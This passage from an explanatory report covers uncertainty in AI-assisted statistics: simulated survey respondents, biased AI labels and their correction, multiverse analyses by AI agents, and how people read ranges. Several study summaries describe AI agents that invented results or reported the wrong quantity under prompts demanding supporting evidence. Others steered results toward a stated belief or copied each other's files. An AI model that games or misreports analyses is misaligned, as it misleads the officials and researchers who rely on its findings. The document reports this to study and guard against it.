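They tested eight models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, on 385 opinion questions from Pew Research's US panel. GPT-4o did best, with simulated answers about as informative as those of 58 real people. A random sample of 58 commuters would give the toll estimate a margin of error of about 13 points, while the formula gives 1 point for 10,000 simulated respondents. On 412 school maths questions, where the models had to simulate how often pupils would answer correctly, each model's results were as informative as those of about 20 pupils or fewer.

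The method works with any model, but a poor one gets wide intervals. The formal guarantee is loose. With m past questions, coverage can fall short of the target by up to √(2/m). The researchers used about 231 of the opinion questions to choose k, so they could guarantee only about 86% coverage for a 95% interval. On the held-out questions, the miss rates were close to the target or below it. As with the corrections from past misses described earlier, the new question has to resemble the old ones, and a proposed toll in one city may have little in common with a national panel's questions about science and health.

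### Current models and shared errors

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested newer models with a simpler definition. A model is worth r respondents if its average squared error over many questions equals that of r people picked at random. Each model was given a question and a description of the population, and it estimated the percentage who would choose each option rather than simulating individual respondents.

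On 961 questions from older surveys, the sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 people. Giving every option an equal share was worth 4 people. Copying another population's real answer to the same question was worth 10, more than any of the five open models. On 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training, the models were worth between 7 and 49 people. Most of these polls came from the US and Western Europe, where all the models do better.

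Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the older surveys, 23. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a random sample of 23 people has a standard error of about 10 points, so the 5-point error in the toll example is not a pessimistic assumption. The model's accuracy also varied a lot around this average. It did better than 23 people would on three out of four questions, but the worst tenth of the questions caused half of its total squared error. The official cannot tell from the output whether the toll question is one the model answers well or badly.

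Asking several models helps very little. If their errors were unrelated, the sixteen models together would have been worth 207 people, but the best combination was worth only 25. Bang and colleagues suggest that the models draw on much the same public record and lack the same information. When the best model was off by more than 5 points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. An official who gets 54%, 55% and 56% from three models has therefore learned little more than they would have from the first alone.

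Real answers are much more useful. This is how Claude Fable 5.2 did on 246 questions from weekly US polls:

| What the researchers added | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 |
| Estimates from twelve other models | 33 |
| Real results for three other questions in the same survey, in the prompt | 39 |
| Real results for ten other questions | 45 |
| Real results for half the survey | 51 |

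The gain was largest for subgroups. Without any real answers, the same model was worth 27 members of a typical subgroup, such as women or young voters. When the prompt included the real result for the whole population, the model was worth 163. Including that result helps because a model tends to make similar errors about a subgroup and the whole population. Suppose the model predicts that 55% of all commuters and 63% of young commuters would accept the toll, and a survey then finds 50% support overall. Adding the predicted 8-point gap to the real figure gives 58% for young commuters and cancels most of the shared error.

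The researchers also fixed their procedure in advance and ran it once on two later poll reports. Each of the eleven models was worth between 12 and 33 people, and all eleven together were worth 34.

A model's estimate can also supplement real interviews. In the best weighted average of the two, a model worth 23 people counts as 23 extra respondents, so 200 interviews become worth 223 and the toll's margin of error falls from about 6.9 points to 6.6. A recent poll would help far more, since for 44 questions that the weekly polls repeated within five weeks, the earlier result was worth 286 respondents.

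### When AI labels mislead research

Language models also label real material, for example by classifying written comments on the toll as for or against it. Researchers then analyse the labels as if people had assigned them. Even a very accurate model can lead to a false finding if its mistakes are related to what the researchers are studying.

Suppose the city receives 1,000 comments from drivers and 1,000 from cyclists, and half of each group is in favour. The AI labels all the cyclists' comments correctly but mistakes 50 sarcastic comments from drivers for support, so 97.5% of its labels are right. The labels show 55% support among drivers and 50% among cyclists, a difference of 5 points, plus or minus 4.4, which is statistically significant. With 10,000 comments from each group and the same rate of mistakes, the margin would shrink to 1.4 points and the false difference would look certain.

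If the AI had mislabelled 5% of the comments at random in both groups, it would not have created a false difference between them. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) explains that estimates are unbiased only if the labelling errors average zero for every combination of the variables in the analysis. Frontier models often disagree about labels, so each probably has its own pattern of errors, and the choice of model can change the result. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that 95% accuracy does not protect against errors that correlate with the variables under study.

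Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this leads to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts, with at least five prompts for each task. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, once with the human labels and once with each set of AI labels.

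These were the results for GPT-4o, the best of the models:

- When the human labels showed no significant difference, its labels showed one 26% of the time.
- When the human labels showed a significant difference, its labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time.

The headline risk of 31% is the average of the error rates for these two kinds of hypothesis. For the smallest models, the risk was about 50%. High accuracy didn't guarantee correct conclusions here either. In one task, some labels that scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure led to wrong conclusions half the time.

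Labels assigned at random produced false differences 8% of the time. The models' much higher rate suggests that their mistakes differed between the groups, as the AI's mistakes about sarcastic drivers did.

Some of the wrong conclusions are less serious than they seem. The researchers treated a difference as real if the human labels gave a p-value below 0.05, so changing a few labels could reverse a result near that threshold, where error rates approached 70%. But errors were also common far from the threshold, and the estimates changed little when the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

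The wide choice of models and prompts also makes cheating easy. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still about 70%. Even an honest researcher has to choose a combination, often without a good reason to prefer it.

All 18 models are from the GPT-4o generation or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the labelling for 14 political science papers with 13 models and three trained human coders. The recent models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other, and most of the disagreements were about texts that the humans also disagreed on.

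That is good evidence that current models label well, but it doesn't settle whether the conclusions drawn from their labels are right. A model that makes half as many mistakes can still make most of them about drivers. Baumann and colleagues removed the texts on which human annotators disagreed, and found no link between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. Many of their tasks had only one annotator per text, though, so some ambiguous texts must have remained.

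### Correcting the labels with a small human sample

The remedy is to have people check some of the cases at random, measure how far off the AI was on average, and correct the overall result by that amount. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this into a general method for averages, medians, regressions and other statistics. For a simple average, survey statisticians already knew it as the difference estimator:

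estimate = average AI label on the unchecked cases + average of (human label − AI label) on the checked cases

Suppose a random sample of 10,200 commuters have written to the city about the toll. The AI labels every reply as yes (1) or no (0), and the official's staff read 200 of them, chosen at random. The AI's labels average 55% on the 10,000 unchecked replies. On the 200 checked replies, the AI put yes where the staff put no 20 times, and no where the staff put yes 12 times. The average difference, staff minus AI, is (12 − 20)/200, or −4 points, so the corrected estimate is 51%.

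The error bar has to allow for chance in both parts of the estimate. The variance is

σ²(human − AI)/n + σ²(AI)/N

where n is the number of checked cases, N is the number of unchecked ones, and each σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. The differences between human and AI labels have a standard deviation of 0.4, so this comes to 0.4²/200 + 0.2475/10,000, or 0.0008 + 0.000025. The square root is 2.9 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.6.

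| Labels used | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 AI labels | 55% | 1.0 |
| 200 human labels | 51% | 6.9 |
| Both, with the correction | 51% | 5.6 |

(The human labels alone give 51% if the AI's labels on those 200 replies also averaged 55%.) The corrected interval contains the true value of 50%, unlike the interval from the AI labels alone.

Almost all of the corrected margin comes from the 200 checked replies. If the AI labelled ten million more replies, the margin would fall only from 5.6 to 5.5 points. The AI labels do help modestly, since the staff would have to read about 300 replies instead of 200 to get a margin of 5.6 points from human labels alone.

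If the AI is bad enough, its labels make the result less precise than the human labels alone. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, this happens when the AI and the humans disagree on more than about a quarter of the cases. *PPI++* (2023) solves the problem by giving the AI labels an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = λ × average AI label on the unchecked cases + average of (human label − λ × AI label) on the checked cases

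*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that this is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the AI is biased. On average, the second term subtracts any bias that the AI labels add in the first. With λ = 0, the formula uses only the human labels, so the best choice of λ can't do worse than those labels alone. For the toll replies, the best value is about 0.67, which cuts the margin from 5.6 points to 5.1.

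### How much human work the correction saves

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the square of the correlation between the human and AI labels. In the toll example the correlation is 0.68, so R² is 0.46, and the staff need to read about 46% fewer replies for the same precision.

Predicting what a person thinks is much harder than labelling what they wrote. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people would rate their own health correlated at about 0.44 with their real answers. The square of that is about 0.2, so a survey could cut about a fifth of its interviews. An ordinary statistical model trained on 1,000 real answers did about as well, and one trained on 5,000 did better. The language model is therefore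 most useful for questions that nobody has asked before.

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that the gains from the weighted version are often small or negligible in practice, partly because a model may predict well for some kinds of case and badly for others. One easy improvement is to keep the AI's probabilities. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) shows that precision can depend on whether the analyst uses the full set of probabilities or only the top label. If the AI gives a reply a 60% chance of being a yes, for example, the reply would count as 0.6 instead of 1.

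A corrected error bar is wider, which also makes real effects harder to detect. In the case with 10,000 comments each from drivers and cyclists, if the staff check 100 from each group, the correction removes the false 5-point difference on average, but the margin of error on the comparison grows from 1.4 points to about 4.5. The city would then usually miss a real 3-point difference between the groups.

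Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested two related corrections, called design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference. Mixing human and AI labels without a correction produced false positives in 30% to 38% of cases. Confidence-driven inference reduced this to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections also increased the share of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. This is only partly a loss, since the uncorrected analysis detected many effects only because its error bars were too narrow.

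More surprisingly, using 1,000 human labels and no AI labels worked best overall. The risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used AI labels. This may be due more to the size of the datasets than to the corrections. Many datasets held only a few thousand texts, and the researchers included a task as long as the human labels covered no more than 70% of its texts. AI labels add little when people have already labelled half the texts. They could be more useful to a city with 10,000 replies and time to read only 200, and Baumann and colleagues do find that labels from strong models can help when human labels are very scarce.

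### What the checked sample has to be like

The correction assumes that the AI's average error on the checked cases is a fair estimate of its average error on the rest. In the basic method, both sets must therefore be random draws from the same population.

Having the staff read the 200 replies that the AI was least sure about would break this assumption. If the AI overstated support by 12 points among those replies but by only 4 points overall, the correction would turn 55% into 43% instead of 51%. Staff can still check difficult replies more often if they select replies at random and know each one's chance of selection. A reply with a 1 in 10 chance then counts ten times, and one with a 1 in 100 chance counts a hundred times. Design-based supervised learning works this way. It requires every case to have a known chance of selection that is not close to zero, much like the pollsters' rule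 for a margin of error.

The AI must also be independent of the checked cases. If the staff keep rewriting the prompt until the AI agrees with them on those 200 replies, its errors there will shrink more than its errors elsewhere, and the correction will be too small. They should improve the prompt on one batch and measure the errors on a fresh one. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) offers a way to use the same labels for training and correction when people have to train a model from scratch with few labels. Its results are consistently more precise than those obtained by setting aside some of the labels for training.

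For simulated respondents, the analyst needs an AI prediction for each of many real people. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies the same estimator to surveys and assumes that the people interviewed and the people whose answers the AI predicts come from the same population. The city could pick 10,200 commuters at random from a register, have the model predict each one's answer from their age, district and usual route, and interview 200 of them. If the model invented the other 10,000 commuters as well as their answers, the method's guarantee would not apply.

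The method also treats the human labels as correct. If the staff misread sarcasm the same way the AI does, their labels will barely differ and the error will remain. Some replies may not have a single right label. For these, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* suggests reporting a range of results that allows for more than one reading.

The correction applies only to the AI's errors. If the 10,200 replies came from a web page where anyone could comment, the corrected 51% would describe only the people who chose to comment, and the city could be as wrong about its commuters as the Delphi–Facebook survey was about vaccinations.

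## Differences between analyses that one error bar leaves out

Analysing the toll survey requires several choices, and different choices can give different percentages from the same answers. The error bar covers only the analysis that the analyst ran.

Suppose a random sample of 10,000 commuters includes 4,700 who answer "yes", 800 who answer "probably" and 4,500 who answer "no". An analyst could treat the 800 in three ways:

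| Treatment of "probably" | Support for the toll | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Count as yes | 55.0% | 1.0 |
| Leave out | 51.1% | 1.0 |
| Count as no | 47.0% | 1.0 |

Each margin is correct for its own row, but none covers the 8-point difference between the top and bottom rows. An official who gets only one row from an AI system has no indication that the other two exist.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) distinguishes sampling uncertainty, which comes from varying the data while the analysis stays fixed, from analysis-space uncertainty, which comes from varying the analysis while the data stay fixed. A standard error measures only sampling uncertainty. More data won't reduce analysis-space uncertainty. With a million answers in the same proportions, the rows would still be 8 points apart.

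### Many teams, one dataset

Researchers first measured differences between analyses in a 2018 project, by having 29 teams use the same football dataset to test whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference.

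Albert Menkveld and colleagues did the same with 164 finance teams, who used 720 million trades in European stock-index futures to test six hypotheses, such as whether the market had become more efficient. The spread of estimates across teams, which Menkveld and colleagues called *nonstandard errors*, was about as large as the standard error of a typical estimate. The project took 343 researchers about 27 years of combined work, which is why few fields have tried anything like it.

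It's often hard to work out afterwards why teams disagreed. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that when 73 teams studied immigration and support for the welfare state, the choices that the organisers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation in results. With AI agents, researchers can run such experiments cheaply and change one thing at a time, such as the prompt.

### How prompts change the conclusion

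Bertran and colleagues had AI agents analyse three datasets: the football data, a randomised trial of whether AI tools speed up programmers, and US election surveys covering TV news and political views. Each agent received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then cleaned the data, chose a statistical model and decided whether the evidence supported the hypothesis. The agents ran on two Claude 4.5 models and two Qwen3 models.

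The prompts conveyed five attitudes towards the hypothesis. One was neutral, one described it as probably false, and one asked the agent to assume it was true. A fourth told the agent to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible evidence in its favour. The fifth made this search the agent's main goal and added "I DONT CARE HOW".

Another AI model then audited each run by reading the full transcript, including the code and its output. It checked for problems such as inventing results, reporting the wrong quantity or omitting an error bar, and passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs. It rejected 21% to 23% of the runs with each of the first three prompts, but 53% and 57% of the runs with the two prompts that demanded supporting evidence.

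The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was higher under the most aggressive prompt than under the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for TV news and 66 points for the programming trial. The audit narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Most of the shift came from the instruction to search for support, while telling agents to doubt or believe the hypothesis had only a modest effect. This suggests that an official who mentions hoping for a majority runs less risk than one who asks the system to find evidence that commuters support the toll.

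Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief can be enough to change the result an AI agent reports. They gave agents a short paragraph describing an opinion, such as that immigration strengthens or weakens support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Agents with opposite opinions tended to report opposite effects. The gap between their results was 72% as large as the gap between those of human researchers with opposing views on the same data. A smaller gap appeared even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration and welfare attitudes were unrelated.

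Belief probably mattered more here because the task required each agent to search, fitting 100 models over ten rounds and then choosing one to report. In the first round, the two sides got nearly identical results. Their results diverged as each side decided what to try next, and the final choice of model widened the gap. Two agents with opposing views, for example, saw almost the same negative estimate. One took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and added more controls.

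Reviewers had trouble spotting this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 final analyses, and at least two of the three human experts on a panel passed 31 of a sample of 40. The experts often disagreed, so the exact pass rate may not mean much. But they were reading a summary of one analysis, much like the methods section of a paper, and the summary could not show how the agent had picked that analysis from 100.

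### 150 agents and a question about trading volume

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude agents analyse every trade from 2015 to 2024 in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each agent estimated six yearly trends. The agents disagreed widely, even though none was given an opinion. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

One task was to estimate the trend in trading volume. Some agents measured volume in shares and found a fall of 4.6% a year, while others measured it in dollars and found a rise of 6.1% a year. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so a reader who saw only one would have had no reason to doubt even its direction.

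The *interquartile range*, the width of the middle half of the estimates, was 10.69 percentage points a year. Among agents that had made the same choice between shares and dollars, it was only 0.11 to 0.25. That one choice explained 95% of the variation. The other trends were less clear-cut:

| Trend | Interquartile range, all agents | Range among agents that made the same main choice | Main choice |
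|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 0.11–0.25 | Dollars or shares |
| Price impact of trades | 10.34 | 1.35–2.59 | Which measure to use |
| Realised spread (a trading cost) | 5.28 | 1.26–3.26 | How to weight trades |
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 1.45–2.73 | Which measure, and whether to ignore its sign |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.005–0.12 | Logarithms or raw values |
| Quoted spread (a trading cost) | 0.43 | 0.003–0.11 | Logarithms or raw values |

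(The figures are in percentage points a year, and the price-impact row leaves out one group of six agents.)

A small choice can reverse a result, as it did for market efficiency. Some agents measured efficiency by autocorrelation, which is how strongly one price movement predicts the next. In an efficient market, autocorrelation should be close to zero. If it goes from −0.05 to −0.10, it has fallen, but its distance from zero has grown. Agents that kept the sign got a typical trend of −0.6% a year, and those that ignored it got +1.6%.

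If 150 teams had each drawn their own sample and analysed it identically, the interquartile range of their estimates would have been about 1.35 standard errors. The agents all had the same data, but their interquartile range was more than 3 standard errors for four of the six trends, and 15 for one of them.

### Review and imitation

Having AI reviewers check the agents' work did little to reduce the differences between their estimates. Gao and Xiao had two AI reviewers rate and comment on each report, then let the agent that wrote it revise it. As many as 42% of the agents changed their measure, but the interquartile range of the estimates changed by less than 11% on every question. Across the six questions, 28% of the estimates moved towards the middle of the group and 36% moved away from it. The reviewers made many criticisms, but these did not lead the agents to agree on which choice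 was best.

Next, each agent saw the five highest-rated reports and revised its own again. This time the spread fell by 80% to 99% among agents that settled on the same kind of measure. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the measure in the top reports. But on trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. It is hard to attribute this swap to better reasoning.

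If a vendor reports that several AI analysts agreed on a result, it matters whether they worked separately. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents found and copied each other's files until the researchers isolated the agents from one another.

### Checking published papers

Gao and Xiao then used agents to test ten studies from a management journal. One agent listed the analytic choices in each paper, and another rated every option as valid, questionable or invalid before anyone had seen its result. A third ran a grid of combinations, or *specifications*, and a fourth checked the code. The ten grids contained 1,755 specifications. Testing a paper typically cost $56 and took about three hours of agent time.

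The agents could reproduce the original estimates in all ten papers, so a reader who had only rerun the authors' code would have found nothing wrong. But the conclusions differed greatly in how well they held up under other valid choices. These are four of the ten:

| Paper | Specifications with the published direction | Also statistically significant | What the check found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | The effect is real in direction but about half the published size |
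| C | 95% | 3% | The published error bars were too narrow |
| E | 22% | 0% | The comparison group included places that already had the policy |
| J | 93% | 47% | Nearly all the significant specifications also show an "effect" before the action took place |

Paper C calculated its standard errors as if units in the same group were independent, which is a common mistake. Suppose a city introduces a toll in 10 of its 20 districts and surveys 20,000 commuters. People in the same district share roads, buses and local news, so the evidence about the toll is closer to 20 independent observations than to 20,000. Correcting the standard errors raised the p-value of Paper C's main result from below 0.001 to 0.15. The estimate hardly changed, so this was a fault in the error bar rather than a disagreement between equally good analyses.

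Paper J shows the risk of relying on the percentages alone. Almost half of its specifications (91) supported the conclusion, a higher share than in most of the ten papers, but 90 of those 91 failed a basic check on whether the action had caused the effect.

In five of the ten papers, the authors assured readers that a choice or diagnostic was harmless, and the data contradicted them. In one paper, they said that excluding some of the treated groups gave similar results, but when the agents excluded those groups, the effect fell to about zero. Gao and Xiao did not choose the ten papers at random, so these figures don't measure how often published research has such problems.

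*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, November 2026) reported a much larger test, covering 324 finance papers and 62,409 specifications. The median paper involved 26 choices. Even two options for each would give 67 million combinations, so the agents varied only the four to eight choices that seemed to matter most.

On average, 68% of the specifications gave an effect in the published direction, and 25% also had a p-value below 0.10. If there were no real effects and the agents had used fresh data, one would expect about 50% and 5%. But the specifications used much the same data as the papers, so even a chance finding would tend to exceed those rates. In 16% of the papers, a single choice determined whether the claim held up.

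The agents reproduced only 42% of the main estimates in this larger set. For 304 of the papers, they found no data or code from the authors and had to rebuild the data from databases that had since changed, so some of the failures may be the agents' own. Among the claims they did reproduce, 41% of specifications supported the published result, compared with 14% for the rest.

### When the spread measures uncertainty

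One could treat the spread across analyses as a missing part of the error bar and add it on, as if the two were independent errors. In the immigration study by Miao and colleagues, the average 95% confidence interval was 0.014 wide, while the middle 95% of the acceptable analyses covered a range of 0.040. Combining these gives √(0.014² + 0.040²), or about 0.042, so by this method the usual error bar should be three times as wide.

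That sum makes sense only if the analyses all estimate the same quantity, are about equally defensible, and together fairly represent those that competent people would run.

The trading-volume estimates measure two different quantities. The estimated trend is −4.6% a year for the number of shares traded and +6.1% for dollar volume. Dollar volume is the number of shares multiplied by the price, so both trends can be right if the price rose by roughly 11% a year. The average of the 150 estimates would be close to 2% a year, which describes neither shares nor dollars. A user who knows which quantity they want can ignore the other group of estimates, which removes almost all of the uncertainty.

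Even the interquartile range of 10.69 depends on how many agents happened to pick each measure. Sixty of the 150 agents counted shares and the rest measured dollars, so the lower quartile fell in the share group and the upper quartile in the dollar group. If fewer than a quarter had counted shares, both quartiles would have fallen in the dollar group, and the range would probably have been a fraction of a point.

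The immigration results have the same problem to some degree. Analyses based on the number of immigrants living in a country mostly pointed to lower support for welfare, while those based on new arrivals more often pointed the other way. Both findings could be true. But specifying in advance which quantity to estimate doesn't remove all the disagreement. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps between agents with opposing beliefs when they did this. Bertran and colleagues did it in all their tasks, and the estimates for TV news still ranged from negative to positive.

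Poor analyses can also inflate the spread. An error bar shouldn't allow for a method that doesn't suit the data, and Balaji and colleagues cite a warning that an unselective collection of analyses can become a "black hole". A badly chosen set may even hide a real effect among specifications that had little chance of finding it. Gao and Xiao point out in their study of finance papers that a true effect can lose significance under options that add noise, so a credible result need not stay significant under every option.

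A narrow spread can mislead too, because similar models may make the same choices. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, gave GPT-5.2 the same instructions as the 164 finance teams and ran it 158 times. For the trend in clients' share of trading, the interquartile range of the estimates was 0.1 percentage points across the AI runs and 1.2 across the human teams. Many of the human teams dropped outliers or excluded the start and end of the trading day, but the AI runs rarely did, and other OpenAI models made similar choices to GPT-5.2. On the more complex questions, the typical AI estimate also differed from the typical human one. Some of the human choices were questionable, so the AI estimates may still be correct, but the agreement among the runs is not evidence that they are.

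Gao and Xiao saw the same thing between vendors. When they repeated the trading experiment with 35 OpenAI agents, 34 counted shares, and the interquartile range for volume fell from 10.7 to 1.7 points. The new agents knew no more about the market. Within the Claude family, 87% of the Sonnet agents measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, and none of the Opus agents did. All 150 Claude agents estimated trends by fitting a straight-line regression, although 58% of the human teams had used another approach. (The wording of the instructions may have encouraged this.)

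The spread across AI analyses is more useful for showing which choices matter than as a number to add to the margin of error. Miao and colleagues do propose a number, the *m-value*, which is the probability that an acceptable analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. One human team's estimate was 12 standard errors below zero, too far for sampling error to plausibly explain, but its m-value was 0.03, so few acceptable analyses would give a result that extreme.

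Of the human results, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the AI analyses, which Miao and colleagues see as a sign of selective reporting. Some of this excess may instead arise because the agents never tried the methods used in about a fifth of the human analyses. The m-value also depends on which agents produced the comparison analyses, and some of these agents had strong opinions.

### Reporting many analyses instead of one

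*Multiverse reporting* means running the analysis with the combinations of defensible options and publishing all the results, along with the choices behind each. For the toll, an analyst might combine the three treatments of "probably" with including or excluding people who rarely drive and two ways of weighting the districts, which gives 12 estimates. If only the treatment of "probably" can bring estimated support below half, the council can settle that issue by deciding what counts as acceptance or by asking a clearer question.

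Screening the options answers some objections to using the spread. Gao and Xiao's agents applied three tests from earlier work on multiverse analysis. An option had to address the same quantity as the original claim, suit the design of the study, and not duplicate another option. The agents labelled options that changed the quantity as separate questions, so an increase in dollars would not count against a decrease in shares. They also fixed the method for calculating p-values in advance, so nobody could choose a convenient one later.

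However, the screening also depends on judgment. When Gao and Xiao repeated the process with a model from a second vendor, it agreed with the first on 66% of the options that both had listed, and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For one paper, the first model found that no specification supported the conclusion, while the second found that 38% did, because the two used different significance tests. For another, support was 10% with the first model and 46% with the second, because the second did not list a control that the first had treated as essential. Gao and Xiao recommend combining suggestions from several models. Subject experts could add options that all the models miss.

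Readers are unlikely to think of the alternatives themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (*Agentic Path Maps*, 2026) showed 48 people AI-generated answers to a data question. Those who saw a single analysis, chosen for its extreme result, gave it too much weight and rarely suggested specific alternatives. Those who saw several analyses reached conclusions closer to the middle of the full set. Three alternatives worked about as well as nine, so the official doesn't need to read hundreds of specifications.

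A written report isn't enough to reconstruct what an agent did. Balaji and colleagues compared the code and the reports for 204 AI analyses and 19 human ones of the football data. The reports alone revealed about 64% of the AI's decisions and 53% of the humans'. They identified 17 choices that many analyses faced and on which they truly differed. The method for calculating standard errors had the strongest link to whether an AI analysis declared the effect real, so the error bar itself can depend on a choice that the reader never sees. (The agents in CausalDS made such a choice when they used formulas that ignored part of the error.)

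Someone who receives an AI analysis with an error bar should therefore ask to see:

- a plain description of the quantity, including details such as whether "probably" counts as yes
- the full prompt, because an instruction to find support can change the conclusion
- the number of analyses the agent ran, and how it chose the one it reported
- the code, and the choice of model and prompt for any labels that an AI assigned
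- a few defensible alternatives, including the one that changes the result most
- the reasons for excluding other options, and whether the agent excluded them before seeing their results

The official can also make some of the choices before the analysis starts, which leaves fewer open. Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents the documented method of one human team from the football project and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's, so the choices the team had left unstated made little difference.

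## How people read a numerical range

Even a well-calibrated range is useful only if people read it correctly. An official who puts "51%, plus or minus 6 points" in a council paper might worry that councillors will distrust the figure because of the margin, or ignore the margin. Psychologists have studied both possibilities, mostly with government statistics and health information rather than AI results.

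### What a range does to trust

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK (1,484,000). One group saw only the figure. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". These were their average ratings on seven-point scales:

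| What people saw | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and verbal statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

People noticed the range, but it barely changed their trust. The verbal statement, "somewhat higher or lower", lowered trust in the number by a full point. One likely reason is that it gave no limits. The range went about 5% either side of the figure, and people who read the verbal statement seem to have imagined more uncertainty than that.

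When the researchers pooled their four online experiments, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the verbal statement. A small drop isn't necessarily bad, since someone who had assumed the figure was exact now has a reason to rely on it a little less. Prior opinions didn't seem to change the reaction. In an experiment on migration statistics, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less overall but responded to the uncertainty much as everyone else did.

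How a range is written may also matter. In the third experiment, a news story reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" lowered trust in the figure by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Adding "±99,000", which describes the same range, lowered it by about half a point. In the migration experiment, neither format lowered trust significantly, so this difference may not be real. The word "estimated" on its own did not detectably change even how uncertain the figure seemed, so it is a poor substitute for a range.

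The last experiment took place in a live BBC News story in October 2019. The story reported that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, and some of the 1,531 readers who took part also saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Those who saw the range thought the figure slightly more uncertain than those who saw only 3.9%, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians behind it about as much. The margin of error was larger than the reported rise, so they could reasonably have been more sceptical of the story.

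In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 points out of seven, even though the top of the range was twice the estimate. A verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26 points. The range had no significant effect on trust in the people who produced the number.

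In a second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, Kerr and colleagues tested a forecast, which is closer to what AI systems often produce. Some participants read that about 591 people a day would die in the coming week. The figure combined the results of four statistical models, although the text didn't mention this. Adding the models' range, 371 to 1,081, did not significantly change trust in either the forecast or its source.

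Some experiments, however, have found that giving a range reduces trust or credibility. Kerr and colleagues cite one in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, describe another in which a range for an acne drug's side effects made the person giving the information less credible. They also describe a possible later benefit of conveying uncertainty. When a vaccine turned out to be less effective than a government representative had said, trust in the representative generally fell, but less among people whose first message had conveyed uncertainty.

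### Whether people notice the width

Readers who accept a range without losing trust may be taking it into account or barely looking at it. The second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues helps distinguish between these possibilities. They showed some people a range half as wide as the original and others a range twice as wide. They also tested parallel verbal statements that the figure could be "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower.

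The width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. There may still be a small effect, since the p-value was 0.055 and only about 250 people saw each width. The original range was also fairly narrow, so even the doubled one extended only about 10% either side of the number. Someone who doesn't know how precisely governments measure unemployment has no reason to think that is wide.

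Trust was slightly lower at the original level of uncertainty than at the lowest level. Average trust in the number was 3.75, compared with 4.06, and average trust in the source was 4.01, compared with 4.34. But trust at the highest level didn't differ significantly from either, so trust didn't simply decrease as the range widened.

The halved range deserved less belief than the original. If the original had 95% coverage, a range half as wide would have had only about 67%. (The paper gives 99.99% for the halved range and 68% for the doubled one, which seems backwards.) Participants couldn't have known to trust the halved range less, because a reader who sees only two endpoints can't tell whether a range is narrow because the data are good or because somebody made it too narrow.

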